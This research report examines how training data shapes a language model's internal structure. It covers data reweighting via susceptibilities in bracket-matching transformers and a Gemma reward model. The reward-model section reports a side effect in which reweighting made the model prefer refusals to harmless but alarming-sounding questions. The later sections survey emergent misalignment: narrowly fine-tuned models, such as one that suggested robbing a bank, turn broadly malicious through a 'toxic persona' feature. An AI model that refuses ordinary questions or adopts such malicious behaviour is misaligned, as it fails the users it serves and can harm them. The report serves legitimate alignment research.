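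This probably worked anyway because the new runs inherited a list of tokens rather than a derivative. Whether a passage repeats an earlier pair of tokens depends only on the text, so it doesn't change between steps or runs. PC2 on the finished network works as a detector for such passages. The new network could build its circuit from other heads without affecting the result, because the weights attach to tokens rather than heads. PC2 picked out induction patterns in all four networks that Baker and colleagues examined, which makes this explanation more plausible.

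Most of the tokens that a finished circuit helps to predict are also the tokens whose loss drives training to form it. Giving these tokens more weight increases the training pressure to form the circuit once the network can respond. This argument does not require a linear approximation around the finished network, which is why the predicted direction of the effect could be correct far outside any linear range.

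The argument also suggests that the recipe works only if the structure depends on a recognisable kind of text and that text helps build it for most of the run. If a structure grew out of an earlier one that depended on different data, the tokens it responds to at the end of training would be a poor guide to the data it depended on at the start. The detector also has to come from a network that already contains the structure, so a developer who wanted to keep an unwanted structure out of a model would first have to train a model that has it.

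## Choosing between two bracket-matching algorithms

The induction experiment changed both when one circuit formed and how strong it was. Wang and Murfet also tried the harder task of choosing between two algorithms that fit the training data equally well. Before retraining any networks, they checked how the new data affected the local learning coefficient (LLC) of each solution. One of their two predictions failed.

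### Two rules that agree on every training string

The task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). A transformer reads a string of up to 40 brackets and labels it true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The string `())(` is true under the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but false under the nesting rule because its third bracket closes nothing.

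Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data, so a network can label every training string correctly using either rule. They tested networks on 1,000 of the omitted strings and scored a rejection as correct. An out-of-distribution accuracy near 0 therefore indicates counting, and one near 1 indicates nesting.

All 270 small transformers trained in the experiment reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but on the test strings 66 scored exactly 0 and 28 scored at least 0.9. Networks with one layer never learned to nest, those with two tended to nest, and those with three varied most. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favoured counting in the one- and three-layer networks but nesting in the two-layer ones, so neither rule is simpler for every network. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the data sometimes changed accuracy on the test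 strings by more than 0.9.

### Deriving the susceptibility gap

When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. To promote nesting, Wang and Murfet therefore wanted to reweight the training data to lower the LLC of the nesting solution and raise that of the counting solution. Their response matrix has one row per solution and one column per training string x, with entries χ_nest(x) and χ_count(x). The observable for each row is the excess loss of the whole network near that solution. The target change is −ε for nesting and +ε for counting. The reweighting follows in three steps.

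1. The two rows are linearly independent, so the pseudo-inverse is χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹.
2. The matrix χχᵀ is 2×2. Its diagonal entries are a, the sum of χ_nest(x)² over all strings, and c, the same sum for χ_count(x). Both other entries are b, the sum of χ_nest(x)·χ_count(x).
3. Inverting this matrix and multiplying by the target gives

dh(x) = ε/(ac − b²) · [(a + b)·χ_count(x) − (b + c)·χ_nest(x)]

If the rows have equal norms (a = c) and are orthogonal (b = 0), this reduces to

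dh(x) = (ε/a) · [χ_count(x) − χ_nest(x)]

The difference in brackets is the susceptibility gap. Wang and Murfet state both conditions, but equal norms are enough to make the reweighting proportional to the gap. When a = c, the factor in front becomes ε/(a − b), so a correlation between the rows changes only the size of the intervention.

Unequal row norms matter more. If the rows are orthogonal and the nesting row has twice the norm of the counting row, the exact formula gives χ_count four times the weight of χ_nest. The plain gap weights them equally, so it tends to select strings that mainly affect the nesting solution.

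### From 1,024 strings to two new datasets

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. They averaged each string's values over the three networks with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (about 0.91) and over the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0), then ranked the strings by the difference between the two averages.

"Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, were at one extreme. This example would be correctly nested without its last two closing brackets. "Almost equal" strings, such as `))()`, were at the other extreme. They have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and their running total of opening minus closing brackets is below zero at least as often as above it. Both types are false under either rule. Wang and Murfet generated thousands more of each type and replaced other false strings with several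 copies of them.

They then measured the LLCs of 15 of the original networks on all three datasets, and trained 100 new networks on each.

| | Original data | Almost nested | Almost equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated strings, as a share of the training data | – | 18% | 36% |
| LLC of counting networks | – | Hardly changes | Falls |
| LLC of nesting networks | – | Rises substantially | Falls much more |
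| Mean out-of-distribution accuracy after retraining | 0.310 | 0.004 | 0.497 |

With the almost nested strings added, all 100 networks learned to count, even though counting and nesting give the same answer on all of those strings. This fits the earlier LLC measurements, in which the complexity of nesting had risen and that of counting had not.

The almost equal strings moved the mean the other way by 0.187, which is at least 2.7 standard errors if the runs are independent. The runs are not quite independent, because each set of 100 combines ten initialisations with ten data orders, but the shift is probably real.

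### The prediction that failed

Wang and Murfet designed the almost equal data to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC fell in all the networks, and most in those that nest. The balance and the retrained networks still moved towards nesting, but not through the mechanism they intended. They suggest that the size of the intervention may explain the difference.

The intervention was large, with generated strings making up more than a third of the new dataset, twice the share in the almost nested case. At the sampled inverse temperature of nβ = 100, linear response would hold for a mixture of h = 0.36 only if the spread of ΔL across the local posterior were well below 0.03.

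But for the size of the addition alone to explain the result, the LLC of the counting solution would have to rise for small additions and then fall below its starting value for larger ones. That would be unusual, and it didn't happen in the magnet above its critical temperature, where linear response overestimated the change but had the right sign.

One possible cause is that Wang and Murfet kept the original w\*, which may not be a minimum of the loss on the new data. The LLC estimate uses the loss at w\* as its baseline, so if w\* is not a minimum, the sampled parameters drift towards lower loss and the estimate falls. This effect always lowers the estimate and grows with h², so the derivative at h = 0 does not detect it. It would be consistent with a fall in every network, but would not obviously explain a much larger fall in the nesting networks. Training the networks briefly on the new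 data before measuring would remove the effect.

The gap predicts only the difference between the changes in the two LLCs. A string that lowers the LLC of nesting by 3 units and that of counting by 1 has a gap of +2, so the ranking selects it as a string that favours nesting. Adding it lowers both LLCs, but nesting's more, as happened here. Wang and Murfet write in the main text that they selected the almost equal strings for their high susceptibility in counting networks, but the recipe in their appendix ranks strings by the gap. The result may therefore agree with linear response and contradict only what they expected of the counting solution.

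Using the exact formula might have avoided this. The following calculation is original to this report and uses invented numbers and only two kinds of string. The target is −1 for nesting and +1 for counting.

| Kind of string | Effect on nesting LLC | Effect on counting LLC | Gap | Exact prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nested | +4 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Almost equal | −3 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

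According to the gap, almost equal strings should be added, but according to the exact formula they should be removed. The norms are very unequal in this example, and they may also be in the real networks, where the LLC of nesting changed much more than the LLC of counting in both tests.

**The susceptibility and the LLC measurement concern different quantities.** The observable in the susceptibility is the excess loss on the original data, but Wang and Murfet checked the prediction with the loss on the new data. To first order, the LLC estimate on the new data changes by

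h · [(nβ)²·χ + nβ·⟨ΔL(w) − ΔL(w\*)⟩]

and the susceptibility supplies only the first term. The two terms can have opposite signs. As another original calculation, take a single direction in which the loss has a curvature of 5, and use the bracket experiment's settings, where the Gaussian pull adds another 5. This direction contributes 0.25 to the LLC estimate. If new data double the curvature of the loss to 10, the contribution measured with the old loss falls to 0.17, but the contribution measured with the new loss rises to 0.33. The correct sign for the almost nested data was therefore not guaranteed either.

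**The generated strings may have a different average susceptibility from the selected ones.** Wang and Murfet described the most extreme strings in words, turned each description into a rule and used it to generate strings. The rule for almost equal strings is looser than the one for almost nested strings, since about 3.7% of random strings satisfy the first and 0.5% satisfy the second. Wang and Murfet also set aside the strings that favoured nesting most, which were true strings, because they found no clear pattern in them.

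An almost equal string might also be easy for a nesting network because of its shape. Li and colleagues call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. An almost nested string has violations only at its last two positions, while an almost equal one typically has many. A network that checks for violations would easily reject almost equal strings, even if its parameters were slightly off. This would explain the large fall in the LLC of the nesting networks, but not the smaller fall in the counting networks.

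**The estimates contain errors.** Each row is an average over three networks, and one of the three nesting networks has two layers while all the others have three. The samples are also strongly correlated. In the standard form of SGLD, with a step size of 0.000003 and γ = 500, the sampler's position in a flat direction stays correlated for about 1,300 steps. If each draw is one step, a chain of 5,000 draws covers fewer than four such periods. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain the results, because it would not give the extreme strings such a recognisable shape or lower the LLC in all 15 networks.

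Selection by the gap seems the most likely of these explanations, because it produces the observed pattern without further assumptions about curvature or noise. But several of them could be true at once.

### Measuring at several perturbation sizes

One dataset at h = 0.36 can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would add the same almost equal strings at, say, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 36%, while keeping the balance of true and false strings constant. At each size, a researcher would measure the LLC on the new data and the average excess loss on the original data. The linear prediction should come from the average susceptibility of the strings added minus that of the strings removed.

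| Explanation | Expected result for the counting solution |
|---|---|
| Perturbation too large | The LLC rises at 1–2% and turns down at larger fractions |
| Selection by the gap | The LLC falls from the start, as the selected strings' own susceptibilities predict |
| Unrepresentative generated strings | The LLC falls from the start, as the susceptibilities of the generated strings predict but those of the selected strings do not |
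| Different quantities | The excess loss on the original data follows the prediction at small h, but the LLC on the new data does not |
| Estimation error | Repeated sampling gives different slopes |

Measuring the susceptibilities of the generated strings would be the easiest step, because it requires no retraining, and it would test two of these explanations at once. The changes at 1% may be too small to measure directly, but a researcher could estimate the slope at each mixture instead.

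Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) did this for a different task in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16×16 grids in which occupied sites form a path from bottom to top. They estimated susceptibilities at many densities of occupied sites between 0.35 and 0.6, and concluded that sparser grids make it easier to learn about the path. They then retrained the network on data biased to different degrees towards sparse or dense grids, and the networks trained on sparser grids did learn faster. This tested the direction of the effect, but the same design could test its size. In the bracket task, integrating the slopes over h would give the total change in the excess loss on the original data, even if the response is far from proportional.

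### A smooth shift with an all-or-nothing outcome

The posterior can switch abruptly between the two solutions even when their LLCs change gradually with the data. When the losses are equal, the free energy formula gives log odds equal to the LLC difference times log n, where log n is about 12.2 here. The nesting solution therefore goes from 10% to 90% of the posterior weight when the LLC difference changes by only 0.36. This is the same S-shaped response as for two competing regions, except that the LLC difference now drives the odds.

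Taken literally, though, this formula fits the original runs badly. Networks of both kinds appeared, and if the mean accuracy of 0.310 is roughly the share of networks that nest, the two LLCs would have to agree to within about 0.07, which would be a remarkable coincidence. More likely, a run's initial weights and data order bias it towards one solution, so the runs don't split according to the solutions' posterior weights.

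Suppose, as a rough model, that each run has a random leaning toward nesting, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and learns to nest if its leaning exceeds 0.5. About 31% of runs then nest. If new data shift every leaning up by 0.5, the share rises to 50%, close to the almost equal result. If they instead shift every leaning down by 2, fewer than 1% of runs nest, much like the almost nested result. Linear response from the original share would predict about −40% for that second shift. Every run still learns one rule or the other, and the data only change which runs cross the threshold.

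Even a perfect first-order estimate of the LLCs would not tell a developer how much data to add. That depends on how many runs lie near the threshold, which the susceptibilities of finished networks don't measure. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes the related point that the susceptibility framework does not test whether a response is reproducible when training actually continues. A developer could find out directly by retraining at several mixtures with many seeds, as Wang and Murfet did at one mixture for each kind of string. This is feasible for networks with about 150,000 parameters, but a developer of a large model may be able to afford only one full run. For that developer, a shift in the mean from 0.310 to 0.497 would make nesting more likely, but the odds would still be close to even.

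## Reward models and emergent misalignment

The two bracket-matching rules illustrate a general problem on a small scale. Developers of large models also choose training data hoping to get a particular solution, and they often can't tell from the loss which one they got. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that this makes the link between data and internal structure central to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want.

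### From data to structure to behaviour

Most alignment methods, such as fine-tuning a model on selected examples or training it on human preferences, work by changing the training data, so they shape the model's internal structure only indirectly. The data rarely determine a single solution, and two networks with the same loss can behave differently on new inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that tests alone can't establish that a model is safe, and that developers need to know how data produce structure and how structure determines the model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data.

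Experiments support parts of this argument. Networks learn in stages that follow the structure of the data. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues learned the strongest distinctions first, and the transformers of Hoogland and colleagues learned common short sequences before they formed the induction circuit. The bracket-matching networks can have equal accuracy in training yet behave in opposite ways on new strings.

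Other parts are conjecture. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state as their "position" that differences in generalisation come from differences in internal algorithms. They also argue that a model could end up misaligned even if the data specify the right behaviour perfectly. The aligned solution might have the lowest possible loss but be complex, while a misaligned shortcut has a slightly higher loss and a lower local learning coefficient (LLC). By the free energy formula, the posterior then favours the shortcut until there are enough examples for its higher loss to outweigh its simplicity. Whether this matters for real models depends on the hypothesis that training favours the same solutions as the posterior. Their main support is the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, in which training approached the simpler solution first and then left it. This makes the possibility of a misaligned shortcut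 worth taking seriously, but is far from showing that large models get stuck in one.

They also answer the objection that trial and error has been enough so far. They reply that early steam engines were also built by trial and error, but higher pressures led to fatal accidents, and safety then required thermodynamics. The analogy is a good reason to want some theory of how data shape models, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one.

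### Reweighting the data of a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) made the first use of patterning on a large model. They tried to remove a bias from a reward model, a more modest goal than changing a model's values. A reward model scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. It learns from pairs of responses in which people or other models have chosen the better one. The chosen response is often the longer one, and reward models amplify this pattern into a strong preference for length and formatting.

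They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, on about 75,000 pairs. To measure the bias, they used RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles. In Easy pairs the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The original reward model chose the correct response in 87.6% of Easy pairs but only 42.4% of Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

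The observables were the model's losses on the three kinds of pair, instead of a component's excess loss. The susceptibilities became training weights in four steps.

1. Estimate the susceptibility of each observable to each training pair.
2. Set a target that raises the Easy loss by 2 units and lowers the Normal and Hard losses by 1 and 2.
3. Apply the pseudo-inverse of the response matrix to the target, which gives each pair a score s. Its new weight is 1 + αs, where α is the strength of the intervention.
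4. Train a new reward model with these weights. If a weight is negative, as it was for 5.3% of pairs, swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the weight's absolute value.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet also tried a finer target, with separate losses for five subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each row is an average over five runs, except the last, which is a single run.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
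|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |
| Based on length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

With three losses, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy pairs. The model relied less on style but didn't get better at recognising correct answers, since accuracy on Normal pairs fell slightly. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features while the model runs, gained 10.3 points on Hard pairs in its main version and 13.2 in a version that used samples from RM-Bench. Those figures come from other reward models, so they support little more than a claim of comparable performance.

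The length-only weights are a more informative comparison. They favour pairs in which the chosen response is shorter, and their overall size is about the same. They overshot, making the model do better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. So the susceptibilities contributed something beyond "prefer shorter answers", although nobody tuned the strength of the length-only weights.

RM-Bench was both the target and the test, so the results on it are less impressive than they look. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark, but Wang, Donoway and Murfet consulted it when choosing the target and strength, so it isn't a fully independent check either.

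The weights also helped models for which nobody had computed susceptibilities, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 13.6 in the 27-billion one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model from Meta. This fits the explanation suggested for the induction experiment, that much of what carries over to a new run is a list of useful data and not a derivative tied to one network. Being able to reuse the weights also makes it easier to justify computing the estimates, which took about 2,000 hours on current graphics processors for the 9B model.

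### A reward model that learned to prefer refusals

The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Each question is paired with a helpful answer, which is correct, and a refusal, which is incorrect. On the Easy version of these pairs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, and had reversed the preference in more than a quarter of them. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard pairs remained.

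The method had partly produced the change that the target specified, which was a higher loss on all Easy pairs, including those in which the longer response was better because it answered the question. The finer target avoided most of this damage but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more. Encouragingly, the developers could interpret the weights well enough to find the cause, but they could look for it only because RM-Bench happened to test for excessive refusals.

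### An adjusted tendency, as far as anyone can tell

The intervention was far too strong for linear response to predict the size of its effect. At the strength used, the predicted changes in the three losses are almost exactly the targets of +2, −1 and −2. A loss can't fall below zero, so the Normal loss could fall by 1 only if it started at 1 or higher, which is worse than the loss of log 2 (about 0.69) for a reward model that scores every pair equally. Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge this. They take only the direction from linear response, and call its usefulness at this strength "an empirical finding of this paper, not a consequence of the theory".

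They also swept over several targets and strengths, and reported one weaker setting in detail. The table compares the style bias at the two settings, computed here as accuracy on Easy pairs minus accuracy on Hard pairs. A negative number means the model now favours plainer responses. The results for the weaker setting come from a single run.

| Subject | Original | Weaker intervention | Stronger intervention |
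|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | 21.0 | −0.4 |
| Code | 43.9 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 51.5 | 42.1 |
| Harmless but alarming questions | 21.4 | −17.7 | −36.9 |

The stronger intervention removed the bias in chat, did not change it in code, and reversed it for the alarming questions. The weaker intervention gave an intermediate value wherever the bias changed. The interventions seem to have adjusted an existing tendency, and the results can be explained without a jump to a separate solution. However, two interventions are too few to rule out a jump between them, and they also differ slightly in direction because the weaker one put relatively more emphasis on raising the Easy loss.

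The sizes of the changes don't follow linear response either. The predicted change in loss grows by a factor of 2.5 for Hard and 1.25 for Easy from the weaker setting to the stronger. The measured change in accuracy, averaged over five runs, grew by a factor of about 1.5 for Hard and 2.1 for Easy. Accuracy is only a rough stand-in for loss, so a proper test would measure the losses at many strengths, starting well below the ones used here.

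### When narrow training makes a model broadly harmful

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a much more surprising result than a preference for long answers. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial or car-repair advice. In one example, a model fine-tuned on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

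Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) looked for the internal structure responsible for emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active only some of the time. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. It became more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

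They suggest that the model learns many characters during its initial training, and that fine-tuning amplifies the malicious ones because they are more likely to give the bad advice in the data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering single features raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

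This is some of the best evidence that data shapes a model's structure and that structure shapes generalisation, because changing the feature changes the behaviour. The link between fine-tuning and the feature is also well supported. The evidence that the feature came from the original web text is weaker, since a feature can respond to stories about villains without having come from those particular stories.

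The fine-tuning data, like the bracket strings, also appear to fit two solutions. A model could learn to give only bad financial advice, or it could become harmful in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach. It also reports, as does *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), that Soligo and colleagues trained the narrow solution by adding a penalty. A lower LLC for the general solution would explain why it is easier to reach, but these results don't show that its LLC is lower, because efficiency and stability aren't the same as the LLC.

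### Is there a sudden transition during training?

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a setting simple enough to follow closely. They froze the original model and trained only a small addition to it, called a LoRA adapter. In the simplest version, the adapter adds the product of two vectors to one weight matrix, so researchers can watch a single direction change. Models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

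*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes the models as learning the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The transition was visible both in the adapter's parameters and in how misalignment scaled, and it occurred in several model families and sizes. On this account, the internal and behavioural changes occur together.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the set-up with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba and one of the same datasets (risky financial advice). At each step they compared the adapter's movement over the previous five steps with its movement over the next five. Their measure is −1 if the adapter keeps going in a straight line and +1 if it turns back completely.

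This measure spiked at about step 200 when the model was first trained on bad advice, but the spike didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, which alternated between good and bad advice, the measure rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. The paper concludes that no reproducible internal transition predicted the behaviour.

This challenges the earlier result seriously but not decisively. The experiment used one model, and Rao and colleagues saw the spike in one adapter but compared it with misalignment scores from a larger one. They report similar oscillations in both adapters, which partly addresses this mismatch. A closer test would compare the two curves from the same run, with many repeats.

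Their alternating design also tested for hysteresis, the dependence on history seen in the cold magnet. They found apparent hysteresis, but it was largely an effect of answer length. At first, about 40 examples of good advice were enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice. However, the good answers in the data were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

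### Could the measure create the jump?

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that apparently sudden gains in language models' abilities can come from the choice of metric. If a test gives credit only above some threshold, a steady improvement will look like a jump. Emergent misalignment is open to the same objection because it is often measured with thresholds. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that many studies ask another language model to score each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and count the answer as misaligned if alignment is below 30 and coherence is above 50.

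Suppose the average alignment score falls steadily from 90 to 10 over 800 training steps, and individual answers are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 5. The share of answers scoring below 30 would jump from about 2% at step 500 to 98% at step 700, even though the average fell at a constant rate. If real answers were either clearly good or clearly bad, with few in between, the threshold would make little difference. Researchers should therefore publish the whole distribution of scores, not just the share below 30.

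Zhang and colleagues used the average scores themselves. Across several models and datasets, misalignment in most cases rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell, with some fluctuations. They also tried different learning rate schedules, hoping to find a solution with equally low loss and less misalignment. They didn't find one, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they evaluated more answers.

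These results favour a gradual account, but they don't rule out a sudden change during training. A graph of misalignment against loss doesn't show how fast the loss fell, so a run could have passed through most of the curve in a few steps. Zhang and colleagues found no second solution, but they tried only some schedules, and they acknowledge that their runs may have reached different minima that all produce misalignment.

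The metric objection applies less directly to a change in the adapter's parameters, because no judge scores them. The internal transition that Turner and colleagues reported therefore matters, as does the failure to reproduce it. The evidence is strong that narrow training can produce broad misalignment, but mixed on whether it does so through a genuine phase transition.

### How much harmful data does it take?

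The experiments most relevant to linear response vary the share of harmful data, because that share is the perturbation size h. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect examples when these were subtly wrong health advice, and at 75% when they were insecure code.

The toxic persona feature changed much earlier, with its activity already substantially higher at 5% incorrect data, when the misalignment score was still 0%. So the internal and behavioural changes didn't begin at the same proportion of incorrect data, at least by these measures. But the score came from a strict judge with a threshold and only 44 prompts, so it could easily have missed a small shift in behaviour.

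*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports another way a score near zero can mislead. The experiment mixed recipes from a set of 3,000 fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and a set of 3,000 ordinary recipes without fish, so that 10%, 20% or 30% of each training set was harmful. Adding the harmless recipes could suppress misalignment on ordinary questions, but misalignment reappeared when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes. Its rate rose with the share of harmful recipes in both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The share at which a model appears to become misaligned therefore depends on the test questions.

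The tested mixtures are too far apart to show whether misalignment jumps at a particular share of harmful data or rises steeply but smoothly. Either way, a developer who extrapolates from small shares can miss the rise, the same danger that arose with two competing solutions. Misalignment scores were 0% both with no harmful data and with 5%, so a straight line through them predicts no misalignment at any share, which is badly wrong at 75%.

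### No susceptibility through the onset

Nobody appears to have published measurements of a susceptibility through the onset of emergent misalignment, either during a training run or across different shares of harmful data, so we don't know whether it would peak, change sign or stay level. We can't infer the answer from the linear network or the bracket-matching transformers, because emergent misalignment starts from a large pretrained model that already contains the relevant characters.

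The closest existing work uses influence functions, an older method related to susceptibilities. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, that the worst examples differ from model to model, and that approximate influence functions can find them. A developer could use this to decide which examples to remove first. But influence functions can rank examples correctly even if the model's response isn't proportional to the change in the data, so the result provides little evidence about how far one could extrapolate from a small change.

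Anyone who makes the missing measurement will have to choose the observable carefully. The share of answers that a strict judge labels misaligned could have a slope too small to detect at low h, even if the model's internal activity is changing. The activity of the toxic persona feature, or the loss on a fixed set of harmful answers, would probably show a detectable change at lower h. Researchers would also need to repeat the measurement at several shares of harmful data, because a clear slope at 5% wouldn't show how much behaviour changes at 25%.

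## Predicting large changes from the posterior

A susceptibility measured at 5% harmful data can't show what happens at 25%, but the posterior at 25% is well defined. Its density is proportional to exp(−nβ(L + hΔL))·π at every mixture h, and linear response uses only its first derivative in h, at h = 0. Several other methods also use the posterior but don't assume that h is small. Researchers have tried parts of two of these methods on neural networks, by measuring susceptibilities at several mixtures and by comparing known solutions on changed data. The others come from physics and statistics, and nobody appears to have used them to predict how a network responds to new data.

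The two-region model is a convenient test for all of them. As before, nβ = 1,000, Δ = 0.1, and φ is 0 in U and 1 in V, so ⟨φ⟩ is V's share of the posterior weight. The calculations for this model and for the magnet below are original and unpublished.

### Adding higher-order terms

The simplest extension keeps the derivative at h = 0 and adds the second, third and later ones. Each differentiation brings down another factor of −nβ·ΔL, so the k-th derivative of ⟨φ⟩ is

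(−nβ)^k · κ(φ, ΔL, …, ΔL)

where κ is the joint cumulant of φ and k copies of ΔL. For k = 1 this is the covariance. For k = 2 it is the average of (φ − ⟨φ⟩)·(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩)². Multiplying the k-th derivative by h^k/k! gives its contribution to the predicted change. The extra terms need no new kind of sampling, but they need many more draws, because high-order cumulants depend heavily on rare, extreme samples.

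Elliott and Murfet derive a higher-order correction to the susceptibility by expanding in powers of 1/(nβ). This correction gives a more accurate derivative at h = 0, but it doesn't extend the range of h over which that derivative is useful.

Even with perfect cumulants, more terms need not help. The table shows the predicted rise in V's share.

| Highest order kept | Equal weights, h = 0.02 | Equal weights, h = 0.05 | V at 0.1%, h = 0.05 | V at 0.1%, h = 0.1 |
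|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −1.35 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 5.16 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 7 | 0.37 | −11.3 | 0.12 | 4.48 |
| True change | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.96 |

The sums approach the true value in the first and third columns. In the second column they oscillate around it by increasing amounts, and in the fourth they overshoot it at order 5 and by much more at order 7.

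The reason lies in the normalising integral, which is proportional to π_U + π_V·exp(nβΔh), with both shares at their values for h = 0. This is positive for every real h. For complex h, however, the exponential can be negative, and the integral is zero wherever exp(nβΔh) = −π_U/π_V. Since ⟨φ⟩ has this integral in its denominator, it is infinite at those points, and a power series can't converge beyond the nearest one. The series therefore converges only for

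h < √(ℓ² + 9.87) / (nβ·Δ)

where ℓ is the log odds of V at h = 0 and 9.87 is the square of 3.14159. With equal weights ℓ = 0 and the limit is 0.031. With V at 0.1%, ℓ = −6.9 and the limit is 0.076.

In 1952 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee used zeros of this kind to explain phase transitions. A finite system has no zeros on the real axis, so its response is smooth. As the system grows, the zeros move toward the axis, and the transition happens where they reach it. In the two-region model, the nearest zeros lie directly above and below the crossing at a distance of 3.14/(nβΔ), so the series converges over a smaller range when the posterior is colder.

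A continuous transition has the same problem. For the quartic loss w⁴/4 with a tilt −hw, at nβ = 10,000, the nearest zero of the partition function is about 0.0024 from h = 0. The linear prediction at h = 0.01 was already three times too large, and adding higher-order terms would not correct it because h = 0.01 lies beyond that distance.

Physicists often get past such a limit by replacing the series with a ratio of two polynomials, called a Padé approximant. In the second column of the table, the terms up to order 5 add up to 5.16, but the ratio built from the same coefficients gives 0.51, close to the true 0.49. It works well here because the cumulants are exact. With cumulants estimated from a few hundred correlated draws, the ratio could be badly wrong.

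None of this helps with a local posterior around a network in U, because all its cumulants describe only U. Even the complete series would give only the response of U.

### Reweighting the samples

The samples at h = 0 can also give the average at another mixture without any expansion. The new data multiply the posterior density at each w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), apart from normalisation, so

⟨φ⟩_h = ⟨φ·exp(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩

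where both averages on the right are over the posterior at h = 0. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues use these weights in a diagram that explains the covariance formula, but they don't use them to predict anything. Reweighting costs almost nothing extra, because a susceptibility estimate already requires ΔL for every draw.

The formula is exact for any h, but an estimate from a limited number of draws gets worse as h grows, because a few draws with low ΔL receive most of the weight. If ΔL has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective number of draws is the actual number multiplied by exp(−(nβhs)²). For 1,200 independent draws, the effective number is about 440 when nβhs is 1, 22 when it is 2, and less than one when it is 3. Linear response is generally safe only when nβhs is well below 1, so reweighting might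 make the usable range of h a few times larger.

Reweighting could still have been useful in the bracket-matching experiment, where Wang and Murfet sampled at nβ = 100 and the almost equal strings made up 36% of the new data. If s was 0.03, reweighting would have kept about 31% of the effective draws, and they could have checked their prediction for the counting solution at full strength by evaluating the new strings on the draws they already had. If s was 0.1, almost no effective draws would have been left.

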